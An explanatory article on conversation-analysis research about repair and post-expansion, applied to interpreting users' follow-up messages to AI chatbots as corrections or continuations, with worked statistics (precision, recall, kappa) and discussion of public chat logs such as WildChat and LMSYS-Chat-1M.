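# Telling corrections from continuations in dialogue: repair research and the reading of user follow-ups

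## What a follow-up message can show about the answer before it

People often write back after an AI chatbot's first answer. Their message may correct the answer, build on it, change the subject, or politely hint that something is wrong, and each of these gives some evidence of how well the answer served them. Two bodies of research help interpret that evidence. Conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, describes how people make such moves and how others recognise them. Dialogue-act research tries to turn the moves into labels that a program can assign, such as asking, agreeing or correcting. Both interest AI developers, who would like to use follow-up messages to improve their models.

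Take a user who pastes in a table of rainfall figures and asks a chatbot to plot rainfall by month. The chatbot returns a bar chart. Call the request T1, the answer T2, and the user's next message, the follow-up, T3. The user might now write any of these:

- a correction: "No, I meant totals, not averages."
- an elaboration: "Could you label the y-axis?"
- a change of topic: "How do I get a refund on a train ticket?"
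- a polite hedge: "Thanks, that's nice. It's maybe a little hard to read?"

In a correction, the user treats the answer, or the system's understanding of the request, as faulty, while in a continuation the user treats the answer as good enough to build on or leave behind. The messages about the y-axis and the train ticket look like continuations. The hedge opens with thanks but is probably a complaint. People often delay or soften a response that goes against what the other person wants, which analysts call a dispreferred response.

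Only "No, I meant" can be read in just one way. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use almost the same request for a y-axis label as an example of implicit feedback, which is evidence about an answer's quality drawn from how the user carries on rather than from a rating. They take the request as a sign that the answer fell short. That is fair if the user expected labels and got none, but a user who liked the chart and is now preparing it for a slide could send the same words.

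A follow-up can be a misleading sign of whether the user was satisfied with the previous answer. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers they found dissatisfying. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and replied to the result with "SHORTER". That user had marked the bio as dissatisfying, but someone else could type the same word halfway through an edit that was going well. A jump in topic can also look like dissatisfaction when there is none. Another user got advice on writing a search function and replied with only a line of code. When GPT-5.1 was prompted to detect dissatisfaction and shown the advice as well as the reply, it classified the reply as dissatisfied, though the user had not reported any dissatisfaction.

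### How conversation analysts read the next turn

The sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed conversation analysis in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition*, Schegloff (1991) describes its hallmark as repeated, close study of recordings of ordinary interaction and detailed transcripts of them. The transcripts mark overlaps, stress, stretched sounds and the length of pauses in tenths of a second, any of which may matter to what a speaker is doing.

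The basic unit of conversation is the turn, one speaker's stretch of talk before someone else takes over. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking*, showed that speakers build turns out of sentences, clauses, phrases and single words. Listeners can anticipate where such a unit might end, and the next speaker tends to start at one of those points. Many turns also come in adjacency pairs, in which the first turn leads people to expect the second, such as a question and an answer or a complaint and an apology.

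The adjacency pair also provides the method's evidence. When B answers A's question, B shows A that B took A's words as a question. Sacks and colleagues generalised from this. Speakers normally direct a turn at the one just before it, so each turn displays its speaker's understanding of the last. They called the result a "proof procedure" for the analysis of turns, and analysts now call it the next-turn proof procedure. "Proof" is too strong a word, but the procedure lets analysts use the participants' own readings of each other, which the other party can object to, instead of guessing from outside.

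Schegloff gives a case from a recorded call. One speaker asks for a house number that the other had mentioned. The other replies that there is no phone, and then that there is no phone at all. The first speaker can tell from this reply that the other took the question to be about a telephone number, and asks again: "No I mean the uh house number". That last turn is an example of repair, the practices speakers use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Neither the speakers nor the analyst had to guess what anyone was thinking, because the misunderstanding was evident from the reply.

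A chat with an AI system has the same three slots, which are the user's request (T1), the system's answer (T2) and the user's follow-up (T3). The request and the answer form an adjacency pair. The user can see from the answer what the system made of the request, and an observer can see from the follow-up what the user made of the answer.

A follow-up message can show how the user understood the answer without showing whether the answer was right. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, stress that people in conversation treat the absence of any sign of misunderstanding as enough reason to continue. A user who wanted rainfall totals and didn't notice that they got averages might next ask for a y-axis label. Similarly, *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) says that when AI agents deal with customers, the next user message helps only if it reveals a consequence of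 what the agent just did. A customer who has tried a fix on their own phone can report that it failed, but one whose case depended on a policy check inside the agent's tools may not know whether the check was done correctly.

It is also unclear how far a method built on speech applies to typing. Sacks and colleagues contrasted conversation with "literary and other 'text' materials", because in conversation the participants have to keep showing each other how they understood. A chat log falls between the two, with turns and replies but no overlapping speech or tone of voice. In spoken conversation, a turn addresses the one before by default, and speakers use special techniques to signal that they are addressing something else. Chat users seem to follow this default less closely. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a million logged conversations with ChatGPT, reports that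 users often change topic partway through. One of its examples goes straight from whether a Chinese phrase is a compliment to the general equation of a circle.

Even a follow-up on the same topic may depend very little on the answer before it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested models on conversations with the system's earlier answers removed, leaving only the user's messages. The researchers then read 50 follow-ups that the models handled better this way, and found that many contained enough concrete instruction to act on from scratch. Because the 50 were chosen for this improvement, they don't show how common such follow-ups are. Still, a follow-up like that is weak evidence about the previous answer, since the user could have written much the same thing after a quite different one.

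### Why developers want to read follow-ups

Follow-ups appeal to developers mostly because there are so many of them. Asking users for ratings can disrupt what they are doing, as Liu and colleagues point out, whereas follow-ups arrive without any extra collection effort. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) write that multi-turn conversations are among the most abundant data that language models produce, but typically go to waste. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet, with instructions to answer YES or NO, and gets a full sentence. The user replies, "I said YES or NO only," which identifies both the failure and the remedy. The team extracted around 50,000 follow-ups, each with the answer and the history before it, from 14,000 logged conversations, but most will be less helpful than this one.

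Companies have started to use the signal on live products. In *Real-time RL for Composer*, a post about its coding model, the AI code editor company Cursor lists "User sends dissatisfied follow-up" among the measures in a live test and reports that it fell by 3.13%. Measuring this requires a way to tell dissatisfied follow-ups from other kinds.

Getting from one message to a better model takes five steps:

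1. The move: what is the user doing at T3?
2. The label: which category in a fixed scheme fits the move, and would a second reader choose the same one?
3. Detection: can a program assign that label across a million conversations?
4. The verdict: does a correction mean that the answer was bad, or a continuation that it was good?
5. The training update: does a model get better when developers train it on those verdicts?

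A follow-up can correct an answer without showing that the model should answer other users differently. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Their scheme reasonably classes this as pointing out a fault and supplying the correction. But the recipe was a good answer to the original request, and a model that learned to make all pasta vegan would be worse. The team used a second language model to sort the negative feedback they had extracted from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of those classifications.

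Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from follow-ups. Liu and colleagues found them noisy and got mixed results when learning from them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the signal is strong and blame the mixed results on the automatic judges that researchers use to score the improved answers.

### Precision, recall, prevalence and kappa

A few standard statistics measure the losses along the chain. In a made-up example that covers them all, a careful reader finds 18 corrections in 100 follow-ups. A program flags 20 of the same 100, including 12 of the reader's 18.

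| | Program: correction | Program: not a correction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader: correction | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Reader: not a correction | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are true cases, here 18%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of true cases that the program flagged, here 12 of 18, or 67%. Simple agreement between the program and the reader looks much better, at 86 of the 100 items, but a program that never flagged anything would agree with the reader on 82.

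Cohen's kappa allows for this. It is the agreement between two annotators after subtracting what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.86. The chance agreement, p_e, is what the two would reach if they assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. Both would then say "correction" with probability 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036, and both would say "not a correction" with probability 0.82 × 0.80 = 0.656. So p_e is 0.692, and kappa is 0.168 / 0.308, or about 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Researchers often use kappa to compare two human readers. When two members of Liu's team labelled the same roughly 54 conversations, their kappa was 0.70 for whether a user's message contained feedback and 0.60 for choosing among six labels.

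Precision depends heavily on how common corrections are. If only 5 in 100 follow-ups were corrections, and the program caught the same share of them and raised false alarms at the same rate, its precision would drop from 60% to about 26%.

This matters because nobody has a settled figure for prevalence. In the data Saito and colleagues used, 17.8% of user messages directly followed an answer the user had marked as dissatisfying. Liu and colleagues read 34 conversations from the WildChat log for feedback of any kind and found it in 30 of the second user messages. Most of the feedback in their data was negative. The sample is small, but I suspect sampling error is not the main problem.

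The two teams counted different things. Saito's team relied on users' self-reports, while Liu's team relied on outside readers and a broad definition of negative feedback that includes requests for missing information.

### The two public logs

Much of the research on follow-ups relies on two public collections of conversations. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations, and gave free access to anyone who agreed to the release of their chats. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe a log from their own free website, where visitors could chat with one model or, in a format called Chatbot Arena, put the same question to two and compare the answers.

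| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collection period | 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, with Vicuna-13B in about half of conversations |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Main user groups | people in IT, some arriving from Reddit | LLM hobbyists and researchers |

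Neither group of users resembles the general public. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from the LMSYS log and describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. A user who writes "that's wrong" in such a session may be testing whether the model backs down.

Only about 41% of WildChat conversations go beyond one exchange. The other 59% have no T3, so researchers can't tell from the log whether the user was satisfied or gave up. Neither log includes users' ratings of the answers, so researchers have to add any labels afterwards.

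Both logs are also old. As of December 2026, the latest LMSYS conversations are more than three years old, and the latest in the original WildChat release are more than two and a half. Vicuna and GPT-3.5-Turbo are far behind current models, yet researchers still use these conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildChat data in 2026, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 of its transcripts.

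A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of that traffic. The paper also treats its user-level results with caution, because it had to link conversations through scrambled IP addresses, which identify people only roughly.

A correction rate measured on GPT-3.5-Turbo probably doesn't hold for a 2026 model, which makes fewer and different mistakes. How people phrase corrections may have changed less.

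## How repair works and where the trouble lies

The standard account of how people put things right in conversation is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), which Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks based on tapes of everyday talk. They called their subject "repair" because "correction" suggests replacing a mistake with the right thing, and many of the cases on their tapes involved no mistake. One speaker stops mid-sentence to search for a schoolmate's name, finds "Karen" and carries on. Another starts to say that the bell rang and changes it to "the doorbell rang", although "bell" would have done. Mistakes can also go unrepaired, as when an Avon saleswoman calls a single perfume "the newest fragrances" and her customer just says "Uhhuh".

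A repair shows that somebody treated a piece of talk as a problem, not that the talk was wrong. Schegloff and colleagues concluded that speakers can, in principle, repair any piece of talk. For example, a user who asks a chatbot what a word in its answer means is starting a repair, but may think the answer is fine.

### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

A repair begins with a trouble source, the stretch of talk that someone treats as the problem. An initiation then signals the problem, and a solution usually follows. In one recording, Ken asks "Is Al here today?" and Dan says yes. Two seconds later Roger asks "He is?", and Dan answers, "Well he was." Dan's "yes" is the trouble source, Roger's question is the initiation, and Dan's second answer is the solution.

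Initiation and solution need separate names because a repair can fail. Roger asks what someone thinks, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger says "Forget it." They also need separate names because one person can start a repair that another finishes. Schegloff and colleagues call the speaker of the trouble source "self" and anyone else "other", which gives four combinations:

| | Self supplies the solution | Other supplies the solution |
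| --- | --- | --- |
| Self starts the repair | "this year, I mean this quarter" | A speaker can't recall the first name of a Mr Watts, and the listener says "Dan Watts" |
| Other starts the repair | "He is?" is followed by "Well he was" | One person says "playing around", and the other says "fooling around" |

"Self" and "other" are roles that depend on where the trouble is. In a chat, the user is "self" when the trouble is in the request (T1) and "other" when it is in the answer (T2).

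### Where a repair can start

Speakers get the first chances to repair their own talk, either within the turn or in the brief gap just after it. The listener's turn comes next, and nearly all repairs by others start there. The original speaker then gets another chance in the third turn.

Listeners tend to wait for their place in this order even when they have noticed the problem earlier. In a game of water tag, a boy counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". A girl lets him reach ten before she asks "Eleven?" Listeners often wait a little longer still, which gives the speaker time to fix the problem alone. This is part of a general preference for letting people correct themselves.

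The first two chances for repair don't appear in a chat log, because users can rewrite a request as often as they like before sending it and the log keeps only the final version. In the next turn, the system could ask "Do you want totals or averages?" If it answers instead, a misreading of the request usually can't show up until the user's follow-up (T3).

That follow-up can relate to the earlier turns in more than one way. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, set out the options a speaker has at each point in a conversation. At the third turn, a speaker can carry on with the business of the conversation, query the turn just before, or go back and repair their own first turn. For the user who asked for a rainfall chart, the options look like this:

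| What the user writes at T3 | Trouble source | Where T3 stands relative to the trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Could you label the y-axis?" | None marked | No repair |
| "Averages?" | The answer (T2) | Next turn |
| "No, I meant totals." | The request (T1) | Third position |

All three messages are the third in the chat, but only the last is a third-position repair, because position is counted from the trouble source. A speaker therefore partly chooses the position by choosing what to treat as the trouble. As Schegloff writes, "One's position may be a sort of choice".

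### From "huh?" to "you mean…?"

Listeners who start a repair can be vague or precise about the problem. Schegloff and colleagues list five common forms, ordered by how well each locates the trouble. The chat versions below are made up.

| Form | Example from the recordings | Reply to a rainfall chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Huh?" or "What?" | "Hu:h?" | "What?" |
| A question word | "Who?" | "Where?" |
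| Part of the turn repeated, with a question word | "All the what?" | "Average what?" |
| Part of the turn repeated | "One ten?" | "Averages?" |
| "You mean" and a possible understanding | "You mean Manhattan?" | "You mean the average per day?" |

The order is based on how people behave. Speakers sometimes drop a weaker form halfway through and switch to a stronger one. Told that a visitor is staying until Monday, one person starts to repeat the phrase, gets as far as "Til-", and switches to "oh you mean like a week from tomorrow". If the first attempt fails, the next is usually stronger. Someone who hears that a cousin "teaches there" asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?"

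These forms can also lead up to a disagreement. One speaker says it is about three o'clock, and the other asks "What time is it?" The first says "Three, isn't it?", the second says "I thought it was earlier", and the first gives way with "Oh, two. Sorry." The second speaker doubted the time from the start and asked the question to let the first find the mistake. A user who writes "Averages?" under a chart may be checking what it shows or getting ready to complain.

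The 1977 analysis used English conversations. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, tested whether its main points hold across languages. They filmed families and friends talking informally in 12 languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They took ten-minute segments from as many conversations as they could and coded every case in which a listener started a repair. They also checked whether coders agreed on a shared set of English examples, and analysed only the features with good enough agreement.

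In 48.5 hours of talk they found 2,053 cases, or one about every 1.4 minutes. Three basic types made up 92% of cases on average:

- an open request, such as "Huh?"
- a restricted request, such as "Who?"
- a restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", which gives a possible understanding for the speaker to confirm

In every language, people tended to pick the most specific type of request they could. Without interference, the estimated chance of an open request was 39%. Background noise raised it to 78%, presumably because people who have missed most of a sentence can't ask about one word of it. After an open request had failed to solve the problem, the chance that the next one would also be open was about 17%.

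The figure of 1.4 minutes shows that repair is common, but it can't serve as a correction rate for chat logs. It leaves out speakers' repairs of their own talk, including third-position repairs, and it includes trouble caused by noise and overlapping speech, which typed messages don't have.

Online discussion is a closer comparison for chat logs. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) studied 3,750 Reddit posts and all their comments. In 58% of these discussions, someone started a repair of another person's message, though the discussions averaged 42 messages each. The more useful finding for chat logs is that 45% of these attempts got no reply, whereas the vast majority of repairs in the spoken conversations of the 1977 study succeeded quickly. People writing to strangers can leave a repair unfinished, and chatbot users can do the same by closing the window.

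### Repairing a request after the answer

A speaker uses third-position repair when the other person has already answered a request in the wrong sense. In a case Schegloff gives from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing and says, "Most of 'em. This, this". She says, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." The engineer says "Oh!" and starts again, this time with road names.

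Her first question had seemed clear enough to both of them, so the engineer didn't ask what she meant. She found out that he had misunderstood only when he answered. The repair gave him a second chance to answer the same question.

*Third position repair*, an encyclopedia entry by Mostovaia and Pfeiffer (2023), separates two kinds of misunderstanding that these repairs address. One is misunderstanding what a speaker is referring to, as the engineer did with the question. The other is misunderstanding what a speaker is trying to do. In another of Schegloff's recordings, Portia starts to end a phone call by telling her sister Agnes that she'll probably see her one of these days. Agnes takes this as a complaint that she hasn't visited, and explains how busy she has been. Portia replies, "Oh I know. I'm not asking you to come down."

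The same thing can happen with a coding assistant. Suppose a user asks "Why is this a loop?", and the assistant apologises and rewrites the code without one. The user answers: "No, that's OK, I'm not asking you to change it, I mean why did you choose a loop?" This made-up reply has all four of the components that Schegloff found in third-position repairs, in their usual order:

| Component | In the example | What it does | When it appears |
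| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiator | "No" | Signals that a repair is coming | Usually; sometimes "oh" or "well" instead |
| Acceptance | "that's OK" | Accepts an apology or excuse | Almost only when the other person heard a complaint |
| Rejection | "I'm not asking you to change it" | Rejects the misunderstanding, often by naming it | Often, but speakers can leave it out |
| Repair proper | "I mean why did you choose a loop?" | Presents the first turn again so that it can get a new response | Nearly always |

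Any of the four parts can be missing. The press officer used only a rejection and a repair proper. Portia's reply has an initiator, an acceptance and a rejection but no repair proper, since she wanted nothing more from Agnes.

The repair itself usually starts with "I mean", and speakers continue it in several ways. The press officer contrasted roads with shelters. A radio host had asked a caller who feared driving over bridges what the caller was afraid of, without success. The host reworded the question as "What kind of fear is it?", then offered specific possibilities, such as driving off the edge. Other speakers explain why they said something. Less often, they repeat the original words more clearly or say that they were joking.

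Speakers make an effort to keep the components of a repair in order. In a group therapy session, Ken begins a remark with "Not to change the subject but", and Roger tells him not to change it. Ken answers "No I mea-", breaks off to insist that he is on the subject, and then returns to "I mean" and the repair. He breaks off so that his answer to the complaint comes before the repair itself, which is the normal order.

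Speakers have reasons when they don't start a correction with "No". Kathy teases her guests for dressing up, and one of them, in a suit, asks, "Don't you recognize my uniform?" She replies, "Yes. No, I meant Frieda was wearing a fancy dress." If she had started with "No", that would have sounded like an answer to his question.

Schegloff gives two reasons for treating the opening "no" as the start of a repair, though it is easily mistaken for disagreement. Speakers then rework their own earlier words, not the other person's, and earlier research had found that people don't ordinarily start a disagreement with "no". The second reason may be weaker in chat, where users have less cause to be tactful with a machine. The first still applies, because anyone with the log can check whether the rest of the message reworks the request or disputes the answer.

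Speakers can make a third-position repair only if they can see what the misunderstanding was. For example, a caller with a suspended licence tells a radio host that he works in a driving school. The host, who seems to take him for an instructor, asks what he does at school. The caller doesn't understand the question and says "Excuse me?" He explains that he isn't an instructor only after more confusion. A chatbot user who gets a baffling answer may likewise write "What?" because they can't tell how the system misread their request, and the message will look like a question about the answer.

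Schegloff limited his account to ordinary conversation and warned that repair may work differently elsewhere. He cited a study of job interviews in which third-position repair was absent. Researchers have to study AI chats directly to find out how often third-position repair occurs in them and what form it takes.

### When the user misspoke

Sometimes users correct their own wording. Suppose someone asks for the 2023 rainfall figures, gets them, and writes "Sorry, I meant 2024." The system answered the original request correctly.

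*Third Turn Repair* (Schegloff, 1997) describes the spoken equivalent. One person says that a man is going to make his own paintings, the listener says "Mm hm", and the speaker adds, "or I mean his own frames." The speaker was about to fix the slip anyway, and the listener happened to speak first. In a third-position repair, by contrast, the speaker reacts to a response that shows a misunderstanding.

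Third-turn and third-position repairs can both include "I mean" or "I meant", so the wording alone won't always separate them. Schegloff points to what the speaker rejects. In a third-turn repair, speakers take back something they said themselves, as when a woman says she read a story today and then changes it to "not today, maybe yesterday". In a third-position repair, they reject something they never said, as the press officer does with shelters.

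This test also works on chat logs. A user who typed "2023" and now wants 2024 is withdrawing a word in the request, while a user who asked for rainfall by month and then writes "No, I meant totals, not averages" is rejecting the system's reading of it. A second clue from speech, the length of the turn before the repair, is less useful. That turn is usually very short before a third-turn repair, like "mm hm", and almost always longer before a third-position repair, but chatbots give full answers in both cases.

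Some cases are unclear even to an expert with a transcript. A caller tells a radio host that he had "a very good time" in a civil affairs post. The host says "Mm hm", and the caller hurries to add that there was nothing lewd about it. Schegloff first presents this as a third-turn repair, then suggests in a note that the host may have said "mm hm" with a leer. If so, the caller was rejecting the host's interpretation, and his addition was a third-position repair.

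### A misread request or a wrong answer

Users make many corrections because the system either misunderstood the request or said something false, and these are different failures. Repair-QA, a dataset of third-position repairs addressed to a question-answering system, has an example of the first, given in *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023). A user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*. The system replies that the princess who eventually becomes queen is Elsa. The user writes, "no I mean the name of the younger sister", and the system answers "Anna".

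The follow-up has an initiator and a repair proper. Its trouble source is the user's own question, which could refer to either of two princesses. The answer about Elsa is true, although Balaraman and colleagues describe the system's replies in these exchanges as erroneous. It was wrong for this user because it answered a different question from the one they meant. The system could have avoided the problem by naming both sisters or asking which one the user meant. Making it less confident that Elsa becomes queen wouldn't help.

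Suppose instead that the system had said "Ariel" and the user had written "No, that's *The Little Mermaid*." This correction also starts with "No", but the answer is wrong whichever princess the user meant. Asking the user what they meant would not help, because the system needs better knowledge of the film.

Five possible follow-ups to "Elsa" show how much depends on the trouble source:

| Follow-up | Apparent trouble source | What it suggests about the answer |
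| --- | --- | --- |
| "No, I mean the younger sister." | The request, as the system read it | True, but not what the user wanted |
| "Sorry, I meant *Moana*." | The user's own slip | Right for the request as typed |
| "Are you sure?" | The answer | The user has doubts, or is testing the system |
| "No, it's Anna." | The answer | The user thinks it is false |
| "What about the younger sister?" | None marked | Could be fine or not |

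A user who sends "Are you sure?" is asking the system to check its answer, without rewording the request or saying what might be wrong. The answer may have been good. In the terms of the 1977 study, the question resembles a repair that a listener starts in the next turn. Much like "What time is it?" in the exchange about three o'clock, it gives the other party a chance to find a mistake if there is one.

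A user may also challenge an answer because the system misread the request. For example, a user who meant the younger sister might see "Elsa" and write "Are you sure?" or even "No, it's Anna." Neither reply shows that the user and the system understood the question differently.

People make this mistake about each other in conversation. Schegloff describes a call to a radio show during the Vietnam War. The host and the caller had been discussing both Korea and Vietnam, and the caller said that American troops were "there" under the United Nations. He meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam, called the claim a "cockeyed idea" and told him to check his facts. By the end they were almost shouting. The caller later rang back with a page reference from the World Almanac, and the host finally realised that they had been talking about different countries and apologised.

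Both men had heard the whole conversation, and each could have asked which country the other meant, but someone labelling chat logs can't ask the user. If the user writes "That's wrong", the labeller can safely record that the user disputes the answer. To tell whether the answer was false or was a true answer to another question, the labeller also needs to check the request and the facts.

### Two uses of "third-position"

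Some AI research uses the term "third-position repair" for both kinds of correction. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, first define it in the standard way, as a speaker clearing up a misunderstanding after seeing the response. They then apply it to three scripted follow-ups that they sent to five language models after the models had answered maths problems:

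- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that [the model's answer] is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be [another number]?"

In these follow-ups, the user questions the answer with increasing precision rather than rewording the maths problem. They match the open request, restricted request and restricted offer that Dingemanse and colleagues found listeners use to start repairs. Each comes in the turn right after the answer.

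The follow-up is probably mistaken for third-position repair because it is the third message in the chat. The label has more support for the roughly half of the experiment's problems that had no solution, where the trouble did begin with the question and the follow-up was in third position relative to it. Even there, "Are you sure?" does not repair the question, because it neither supplies the missing information nor changes the problem. Lachenmaier and colleagues also sent the same follow-ups after right and wrong answers, so in their data a challenge is not evidence that the answer was bad.

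Goddard and Gillespie also mix up third-turn and third-position repair. They use "third turn" for repairs that a speaker makes because the response revealed a problematic interpretation, which is Schegloff's definition of third-position repair. In their example, one person says they loved Paris, another says that France is a beautiful country, and the first says, "Sorry, I meant London." This fits Schegloff's third-turn repair better, because the second person understood "Paris" correctly.

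The labels matter when comparing studies because a model could do well in one and badly in another. Repair-QA tests whether a model can work out what the user originally wanted, while the maths experiment tests whether it keeps a right answer and reconsiders a wrong one.

### Corrections that don't look like repairs

Users may not say so when the system has misread their request. Balaraman and colleagues point out that their *Frozen* user could have written "what about the name of the younger sister?" Nothing in that wording marks the message as a correction, and a satisfied user could equally have written it, as with the request for a y-axis label.

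The Repair-QA dataset gives some idea of how often people mark their corrections. The researchers built it from an existing set of ambiguous questions, each with two possible readings and an answer to each. Paid online workers saw a question with the answer to one reading and, to get the answer to the other, wrote two alternative corrections for each exchange, 6,610 in all. The researchers inspected 100 of these and found that 80% were worded explicitly as corrections.

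So about one in five corrections had no explicit marking, even though the workers knew the answer had missed the point and had instructions to correct it. Real users have no such instructions and may mark their corrections less often. Some marked corrections also lack the textbook "no" or "I mean". After the system named the actor from a different leprechaun film, for example, one worker wrote "I was referring to leprechaun origins".

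Schegloff describes a similar case from an office. Marty asks Loes, who looks after the supplies, whether she has a calendar. She says yes and reaches for the one on her desk, apparently thinking that he wants to look up a date. He asks, "Do you have one that hangs on the wall?" Schegloff doesn't count this as a third-position repair, because Marty phrased it as a further request and not as a correction of a misunderstanding. But Loes realizes from it that she misunderstood him, and says, "Oh, you want one."

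## Follow-ups that build on an answer or leave it

Loes had already answered Marty's first question when he asked her for a calendar that hangs on the wall, so the first exchange was complete. Conversation analysts use the term post-expansion for talk that extends an exchange after its answer. Schegloff (2007), in *Post-expansion*, explains that an answer can be enough to end an exchange, and that people show this by moving on to something new or letting the talk lapse. But Hoey (2017) notes in *Sequence recompletion* that they can always add more, so completion is always provisional.

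Chatbot users have the same options after an answer. They can add to the exchange, start a new one or write nothing. Those who add to it may be correcting the answer, but may also be thanking the system, showing interest or asking for more.

### Messages that close the exchange

The smallest addition is a turn that asks for nothing further, such as "oh" or "okay". Schegloff calls this minimal post-expansion, and the turn itself a sequence-closing third, because it follows the question and the answer and proposes to stop there. Jacknick (2011), in *But This Is Writing*, illustrates the main forms with short invented exchanges:

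- Someone asks the time, hears that it is six o'clock and says "Oh", which shows that the time was news to them.
- Someone asks a friend to let them know when they're done, hears "I will" and says "Okay", which accepts both the reply and the friend's willingness.
- Someone asks how the game was, hears that it was fun and says "That's good", which gives an opinion.

The opinion in the last exchange is about the game, not the friend's answer. Similarly, a chatbot user who reads about a famine and writes "that's awful" is probably not rating the answer.

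Speakers are much more likely to close an exchange this way when the response went along with what they wanted. An "okay, thanks" at T3 is therefore some evidence that the answer was welcome, though not that it was true.

Closing turns seem to occur in many languages, not just English. Kendrick, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Sequence organization*, looked for them in recordings of family and friends in 12 languages from 11 language families, and required at least three clear examples in each. They found closing turns in all 12, along with additions that open more talk. In Argentine Sign Language, someone who asks a question may lean forward until the answer comes, then close the exchange by sitting back, without signing anything.

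Chat users can also end an exchange without typing anything, but a log doesn't record physical cues such as sitting back. Hoey counted a silence in conversation as a lapse only if the people were still visibly committed to talking, and these lapses typically lasted little more than a second. A gap in a chat log might mean that the user is reading, has stepped away or has given up. Satisfied users have little reason to type "okay" to a machine, so follow-ups probably underrepresent them.

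### Messages that open more talk

In non-minimal post-expansion, the speaker adds something that calls for another reply. Kendrick and colleagues list four forms that Schegloff described for English. The chat versions here are made up.

| What the speaker does | Reply to a chart of average rainfall |
| --- | --- |
| Starts a repair of the answer | "Averages?" |
| Rejects or challenges the answer | "July can't have been that dry." |
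| Asks the first question again or reworks it | "Plot the total rain that fell in each month." |
| Takes up something in the answer as a topic | "Interesting, why is July so dry?" |

Kendrick and colleagues observe that all of these except taking up a topic deal with some misunderstanding or mismatch between the speakers. Marrese (2023), in *Post-expansion (sequence)*, adds that unwelcome responses tend to lead to expansion more often than welcome ones. But the forms are hard to tell apart, so a follow-up longer than "okay" is not a reliable sign of a problem.

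In one recording, Stan complains that someone "wouldn't behave for anything" at camp. Alan says she behaved okay, and Stan asks, "She did?" Marrese's entry *Non-minimal post-expansion (sequence)* (2023) classes this as a repair. It could also show interest, since people use "really?" and similar phrases to invite more detail. Or Stan may doubt Alan's claim, since he has just said the opposite. A chatbot user who writes "It did?" in response to a statement about a dry July could be doing any of these.

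Repeating part of an answer also doesn't have to signal a problem with it. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, routinely acknowledge an answer by repeating it, and the other person often repeats it again to confirm. Kendrick and colleagues found that speakers who repeat an answer this way are neither questioning it nor treating it as unclear. A rule that counts every repeated phrase as a sign of trouble would misclassify these repeats.

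Talking to a chatbot is more like talking to a teacher than chatting with a friend, because one side is supposed to know the answers. Jacknick recorded grammar lessons in an advanced English class for adults and looked at cases where a student spoke up unprompted, the teacher responded and the same student followed up. Five lessons contained 68 such follow-ups. Some students just said "oh" or "okay", but others openly rejected the teacher's answer to a question they had asked, despite the teacher's standing as the expert. Users have even less reason to defer to a chatbot.

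### "You failed" or "now I want more"

The reworked request is the hardest form to interpret. In another of Jacknick's invented exchanges, a host invites someone over to watch a game, and the other person says they'll probably stay in. The host replies, "We just got a new big screen TV." The two have understood each other, and the host is reworking the invitation to turn the no into a yes.

The chat equivalent is easy to recognise after a refusal. Suppose a user asks for the maximum dose of a drug, the system declines, and the user writes "I'm a nurse." The user didn't get what they asked for and is trying again.

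Most chatbot answers aren't refusals, though. When a user asks for an Instagram bio, gets one and writes "shorter", a reader can't tell from the bio whether it was what the user wanted. Schegloff's category of reworked requests covers those that follow an unwelcome response, so the reader can't put "shorter" in that category without first deciding that the bio was unwelcome, which is what they were trying to find out.

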